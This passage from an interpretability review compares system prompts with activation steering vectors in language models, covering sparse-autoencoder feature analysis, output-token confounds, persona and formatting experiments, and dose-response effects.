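Sparse autoencoder features could give a finer comparison than heads, because one head may do several jobs. But putting the steering vector itself into the autoencoder and reading off its features can mislead. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They used a vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct it) from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

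An autoencoder calculates the strength of a feature roughly as

feature strength = max(0, w · h + b)

where h is a hidden state and w and b are numbers learned for that feature. The steering vector was much shorter than an ordinary hidden state, so b dominated the result. The two strongest features had strengths of 95.04 and 36.34. When Mayne and colleagues put in a vector of zeros, which contains no information at all, the same two features came out at 89.06 and 35.94.

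Making the steering vector longer, for example by multiplying it by 10, doesn't solve the problem, because the vector still lacks the components that ordinary hidden states share whatever the text. For the strongest feature, these components usually make w · h very negative, and a bias b of 86.2 cancels this out. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, so subtraction removes these components and b activates the feature by itself.

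The formula also can't give a feature a negative strength. A steering vector may work partly by weakening features, and 51.2% of the features active on the extraction prompts were stronger on the negative prompts, which went against corrigibility. The autoencoder gives such features a strength of zero, and it may give positive strengths to others in their place. For example, one feature active only on the negative prompts had a cosine of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on any of the prompts. The steering vector pointed away from the first, so the autoencoder gave the second a positive strength.

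Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the full hidden states first, then subtracting the feature strengths. A feature with a strength of 2 on positive prompts and 5 on negative ones then gets −3. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), recent methods build steering vectors this way, from features that are stronger on either the positive or the negative prompts.

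### Features in complete runs

The same approach can be used to compare prompting with steering. An experimenter can decompose the hidden states of a prompted run, a steered run and a plain run, then subtract the plain run's feature activations from those of the other two. This method keeps the components that the hidden states share until after the decomposition, shows which features weaken as well as which strengthen, and includes the vector's effects on later layers. Strong steering may still move the hidden states outside the range on which the autoencoder was trained, so the experimenter should check how accurately it reconstructs them.

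No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported how many features a prompted run and a steered run share. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues come closest in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025). They looked for the features that make task vectors work in Gemma 1 2B. Their task vectors are average hidden states at the arrow in demonstrations such as "hot → cold". Decomposing these vectors directly gave mostly irrelevant features, so they adjusted the feature strengths to use as few features as possible while the rebuilt vector still made the model perform the task. This removed about 70% of the features without weakening the vector.

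Some of the remaining features could make the model perform a task without demonstrations. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8% of these features' activation was on the arrows, just before the model had to answer. The researchers also found task-detection features, which had 96.76% of their activation on the demonstrated answers, where the task had just been completed. Disabling the detection features substantially weakened the execution features for most tasks.

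This suggests that demonstrations activate detection features, which then activate execution features, while a task vector activates the execution features directly. The two methods would then converge at the execution features. However, the vectors came from demonstration prompts, so we would expect many of their features to be active on such prompts anyway. Kharlapenko and colleagues also didn't measure which features became active later in a steered run, so their results don't show how much the later features overlap.

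Counting the features that a prompted run and a steered run share could mislead if the count includes features that don't affect behaviour. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that ask for a direct answer. Steering with selected features improved accuracy more than steering with the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and it transferred better to another dataset. The paper suggests that the average difference mainly reflects the dataset. The two runs could therefore share many features that reflect the dataset and still reason differently.

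### Agreement that the output words force

Some convergence is unavoidable by the last layer. If a prompted model and a steered model are both about to write "Sorry", both final hidden states must give "Sorry" a high probability. Features that help produce the word will probably be active in both runs, even if the earlier layers differed.

Prompts and steering vectors can also activate the same later features because the replies already contain the same words. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured a vector's effects by letting the steered model write a text and then running that text through the model without steering. For example, steering with a feature for months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", strengthened features for the digits of years, because the model had started to write years. This method helps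 predict what a vector will make a model write, but a prompt that led to the same text would get the same result even if it worked by a different mechanism.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show how much of a vector's effect can depend on the output words. They had four models classify behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected by answering A, B or C. They extracted steering vectors with one assignment of letters, including a vector that moved the model from "taboo" to "expected", and then reassigned the letters. A vector that carried the meaning "expected" should have favoured whichever letter now stood for it.

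Averaged over the models, the vectors mostly kept favouring the old letters. With the original assignment, steering raised the target's score relative to its alternative by 4.63. With the five other assignments, it raised the relative scores of the old letters by 3.00 to 4.13 and changed those of the intended meanings by −0.97 to 2.18. The preference for the old letters was weak halfway through the models and strongest about three quarters of the way through.

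Gao and colleagues also isolated the part of each vector that lay along a few directions that strongly affect the letters' logits. This part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters, while the rest kept 1.0%. An instruction to choose "expected" and a vector that favours C could therefore both activate features for writing C, which would look like convergence in an overlap figure. Reassigning the letters would reveal the difference, because a model that followed the instruction would switch to the new letter, while the vector would still favour C. On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letters.

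Refusal may have a similar problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to break down a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. Most of these features mark a style of language, and only one, which produces the opening word of the refusal, has the causal effect. The three refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared might share a circuit partly because they all have to produce the same opening words.

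### The missing comparison

A direct test would run the same saved replies through a model in three conditions: with a system prompt, with a steering vector and with neither. Some replies should come from the prompted model and some from the steered one, so that their wording doesn't favour either method. The experimenter should match the two methods' effects on logits as well as on behaviour, because similar probabilities near 0 or 1 can hide large differences in logits. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, steering reduced the probability of a correct answer to 0.014 and activation patching to 0.0, but the logit differences were −4.07 and −7.34.

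The experimenter would then calculate how much each feature changes relative to the plain run, at every token in every layer after the steering layer, and multiply that change by the output's sensitivity to the feature. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a similar calculation to trace the effect of steering from feature to feature through successive layers, and the compute required doesn't depend on the number of features.

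Two random sets of 100 features, drawn from 16,384, would share 0.6 features on average, so that baseline is too easy to beat. If the prompt and the vector shared 40 of their 100 most important features, the overlap would be impressive if two paraphrases of the prompt shared 45 and a vector for an unrelated trait shared only 10 with the prompt, but it would mean little if the unrelated vector shared 38.

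The experimenter could then reset the shared features to their values in the plain run, which should stop both methods from working. Swapping these features' values between the prompted and steered runs should preserve the behaviour. For refusal, the experimenter could finally copy the values from an English refusal into a run where the user asked for an answer in French. If the features represent the decision to refuse, the model should refuse in French. If they only help produce the word "Sorry", it should answer the question or start its reply in English.

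## What differences in behaviour reveal about the internal route

If a system prompt and a steering vector work by the same internal route, they should mostly succeed and fail on the same behaviours. But such agreement would be weak evidence of a shared route, because Braun found that steering vectors with very different directions mostly worked on the same datasets. Braun attributed this mainly to how the model represents each behaviour.

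A difference in behaviour between prompting and steering is also easy to misread, because it may come from where the experimenter adds the vector. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards empathy by adding the same vector either at one early layer over the last 15 tokens or at every layer and token. People rated the replies 3.53 out of 5 with the first method and 2.76 with the second, compared with 2.20 for an instruction in the system prompt. The two steering methods thus differed more from each other than the second did from prompting, though each rating is based on fewer than 50 replies.

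### Fifty behaviours

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) compared prompting and steering on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper is also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?* The prompts began "You are" and described a persona. The steering vectors came from layer 15 and were built using contrasting prompts and 20 questions per behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour.

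| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Prompting and steering do not fail on the same behaviours. Their average scores for misalignment were similar, but steering raised hallucination more than prompting did and raised psychopathy less.

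The scores also overstate how well steering worked, because a reply that ignores the question and gushes can still score high for extraversion. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies scored about 80 and 88.

### Missing knowledge or a poor average

Bas and Novak argue that a steering vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. On this view, a Marie Curie vector changes the style of a reply but doesn't add facts about her life unless they are already in the context.

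Neither a prompt like "You are Marie Curie" nor the steering vector contains her biography. The model has to retrieve it from its weights, and the prompt triggers this retrieval while the vector doesn't. This may be because the vector is added at layer 15, too late to affect what earlier layers do with a name.

The paper's results don't fit the explanation perfectly. Personality traits did better than archetypes in the main comparison, but archetypes reached higher peak scores when Bas and Novak varied the steering coefficient. Public figures did worst in both.

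A rival explanation is that a single average vector captures a complex role poorly. A model playing Marie Curie would need different facts to answer a question about radium than one about her childhood. Averaging over 20 questions keeps what the answers have in common, perhaps a formal tone and some scientific vocabulary, but loses most of the facts specific to each one. Frising and Balcells suspect a similar problem with their personality vectors, which average over many characters with the same score.

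Steering can fail even when the model has the knowledge it needs. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested stylistic traits in two models. In both, bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most steerable traits, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least steerable. A model that can write a rhyme needs no extra facts to do so, but repeatedly adding the same vector may not be enough to produce one, as with answers in JSON.

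Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, report a similar failure with instructions to end a reply with a particular sentence. They attribute it to averaging over requests that required different sentences.

They also found that adding a vector extracted from instructions not to use a given word made the model more likely to write it, because the word ranked high among the vocabulary tokens that the vector favours. The instruction has to mention the word, and this mention apparently dominates the average shift in the hidden state at the last token. A model that avoids the word when prompted must therefore be using something that this vector leaves out. Subtracting a vector extracted from instructions to include the word did reduce its use.

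Neither explanation easily accounts for the results Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) report in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*. They extracted vectors for six occupational roles by subtracting hidden states under the default prompt from those under a role prompt, using the same questions. Repeated extractions gave nearly the same vector, and even the vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were distinguishable. Yet steering raised the share of successful answers by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and only up to 7.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. At best, it matched the role prompt in Qwen, and it trailed the prompt by about 20 points in Llama. The roles and method were the same, so some difference between the models must also matter.

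For public figures, an experimenter could compute a new vector for each question. A Marie Curie vector computed on the question about radium should improve the answer to that question if averaging is the problem, but not if vectors can't convey the relevant facts at all.

### Adding steering to a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte also combined prompting and steering on formatting instructions, using six kinds of steering in four models. Accuracy was higher than with the prompt alone in 23 of the 24 combinations. The table shows the results for single-layer, token-specific steering trained on successful replies. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the accuracy to expect if prompting and steering failed independently.

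| Model | Prompt | Steering | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 95.2% |

In Phi-3-mini, the prompt fails 27.5% of the time and steering 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both would fail 10.2% of the time (0.275 × 0.372), leaving an accuracy of 89.8%. The gain came with a drop in coherence, from 84.6 to 82.2 in Phi-3-mini and from 81.5 to 75.5 in Mistral-7B.

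The close match could come from two separate routes, each sufficient to produce the right format, or from a stronger push along a single route. Suppose the model complies with a request once its hidden state has moved far enough in one direction, and each extra unit of movement fixes the same fraction of the requests that are still failing. The prompt leaves 27.5% of requests failing, and adding the vector leaves 37.2% of those failing, which is again 10.2% of the total.

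The results for constant vectors at a single layer favour a shared route. In Phi-3-mini and the two Gemma models, steering with such a vector raised accuracy by at most 2 points without an instruction, but by about 6 to 7 points when the prompt included one. The vectors can't produce the format alone, so they probably strengthen something that the prompt has started.

Stolfo and colleagues used a form of steering that comes close to topping up the prompt's own effect. At each token, they set

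steering coefficient = average projection with the instruction − current projection

If the projection onto the steering vector averages 10 when the instruction is present and a token's projection is 7, they add 3. When the instruction is already in the prompt, this should do little unless the prompt has moved the hidden state less than usual. Steering still improved accuracy notably in two of the four models, which suggests that some prompts fail because they move the hidden state too little in the usual direction. However, they measured the average at the last token of the input and steered at every token, so the steering may often have moved hidden states further than the prompt normally does.

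A vector can also improve accuracy without helping the model follow the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues extracted a vector from requests to be brief and added it when the prompt set a maximum length of one, two, three, four or five sentences. The model kept to the limit more often in all five cases. The vector contained no information about the limit, but a reply that is short enough will meet it anyway.

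### Varying the dose of each

A dose-response experiment would vary the strength of both methods and measure every combination. Bigelow and colleagues came closest to this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations in which a persona, such as a narcissist, answered yes or no to statements about itself, and they steered towards the same persona with a range of coefficients. They measured the log-odds of the persona's answer, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer. The results fitted a simple formula:

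log-odds = b + aα + cNᵖ

Here α is the steering coefficient, N is the number of demonstrations, and a, b, c and p are fitted constants. Since p is below 1, each further demonstration adds less than the one before. Predictions for steering coefficients left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

Effects that add in log-odds can look like synergy when measured in probabilities. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, and the demonstrations and the vector each add 3. Either one alone raises the probability from 2% to 27%, but together they raise it to 88%.

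Addition could also explain why Frising and Balcells saw no effect of steering when the prompt described an extravert. If the description had already raised the log-odds to 6, a vector that moved them by 2 in either direction would leave the probability between 98.2% and 99.97%.

The effects of the prompt and the steering vector add up, which fits Bigelow and colleagues' view that both methods change the same belief, but would also happen if each method raised the logit of the same answer by a separate route. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to push one method close to its limit. Suppose a route can add at most 10 to the log-odds, a long prompt adds 8, and the vector alone adds 5. When the two are combined, the vector can add only 2 more if it shares the prompt's route, but still adds 5 if it uses a separate one.

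The experimenter should therefore keep adding demonstrations until they no longer raise the log-odds, and then add the vector. Accuracy would be a poor measure because it can't exceed 100%, whichever account is right. The output might also have a limit, so a control should raise the answer's logit directly to check that the output can still change.

The published formula describes only the range in which steering has a steady effect, so it can't settle whether demonstrations and steering share a route. Bigelow and colleagues found that this effect breaks down at large steering coefficients. If the route is shared, adding demonstrations to the prompt should make the breakdown occur at smaller coefficients.

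Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found no reliable difference in how fast prompted and steered roles declined over 30 turns of conversation in Qwen. The prompted role might have been expected to fade faster, since a system prompt's share of attention tends to shrink as the text grows. Adding the vector to the prompt raised success in single answers by 5.0 to 7.8 points where the replies stayed coherent, but in Qwen this advantage faded over the conversation. Something that affects both methods may cause the decline, such as the growing number of earlier replies that are only weakly in character.

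### Judging similarity by size or by kind

The full pattern of a model's answers can reveal more than an average score. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, used 46 round objects, 21 of them fruits or vegetables and 25 of them artefacts such as balls. The model had to say which of two objects was more similar to a third, either in size or in kind. For each method, an algorithm used about 2,500 answers to draw a map that placed objects close together if the model often judged them similar. The researchers then compared these maps with maps drawn from people's answers.

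Prompting produced more correct answers than steering in all three models, for both size and kind. The table shows how well the models' maps correlated with the human map for kind.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking about kind | Steering towards kind (difference in means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

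The models already tended to judge by kind under a neutral prompt. Asking about kind made the Gemma models' judgments more like people's, while steering towards kind made all three models' judgments less so. At face value, the two methods changed the judgments differently.

The comparison may be unfair to steering, however. The paper's main text says that the steered models received the neutral prompt, which explained the task in words, but the appendix says they were given only a bare pattern of object names and symbols. If the appendix is right, the steered models may have done badly at the task because their prompt didn't explain it. The vectors came from demonstrations, but that is less likely to be the reason, because prompting Gemma-2-9B with demonstrations gave a correlation of 0.79.

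For size, prompting had no clear advantage in matching the human map. The correlations were 0.63, 0.54 and 0.34 when the prompt asked about size, compared with 0.50, 0.55 and 0.57 under the neutral prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with a sparse autoencoder feature reached 0.56, about the same as prompting. This doesn't show that the two methods led to the same judgments, because two maps that each correlate at about 0.55 with a third can be identical or unrelated.

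Studdiford and colleagues didn't report how closely the prompted and steered maps matched each other. It would be more informative to compare the answers question by question, counting only those that differ from the model's answers under a neutral prompt. If prompting and steering introduced the same new mistakes, that would be stronger evidence of a shared route than similar accuracy.
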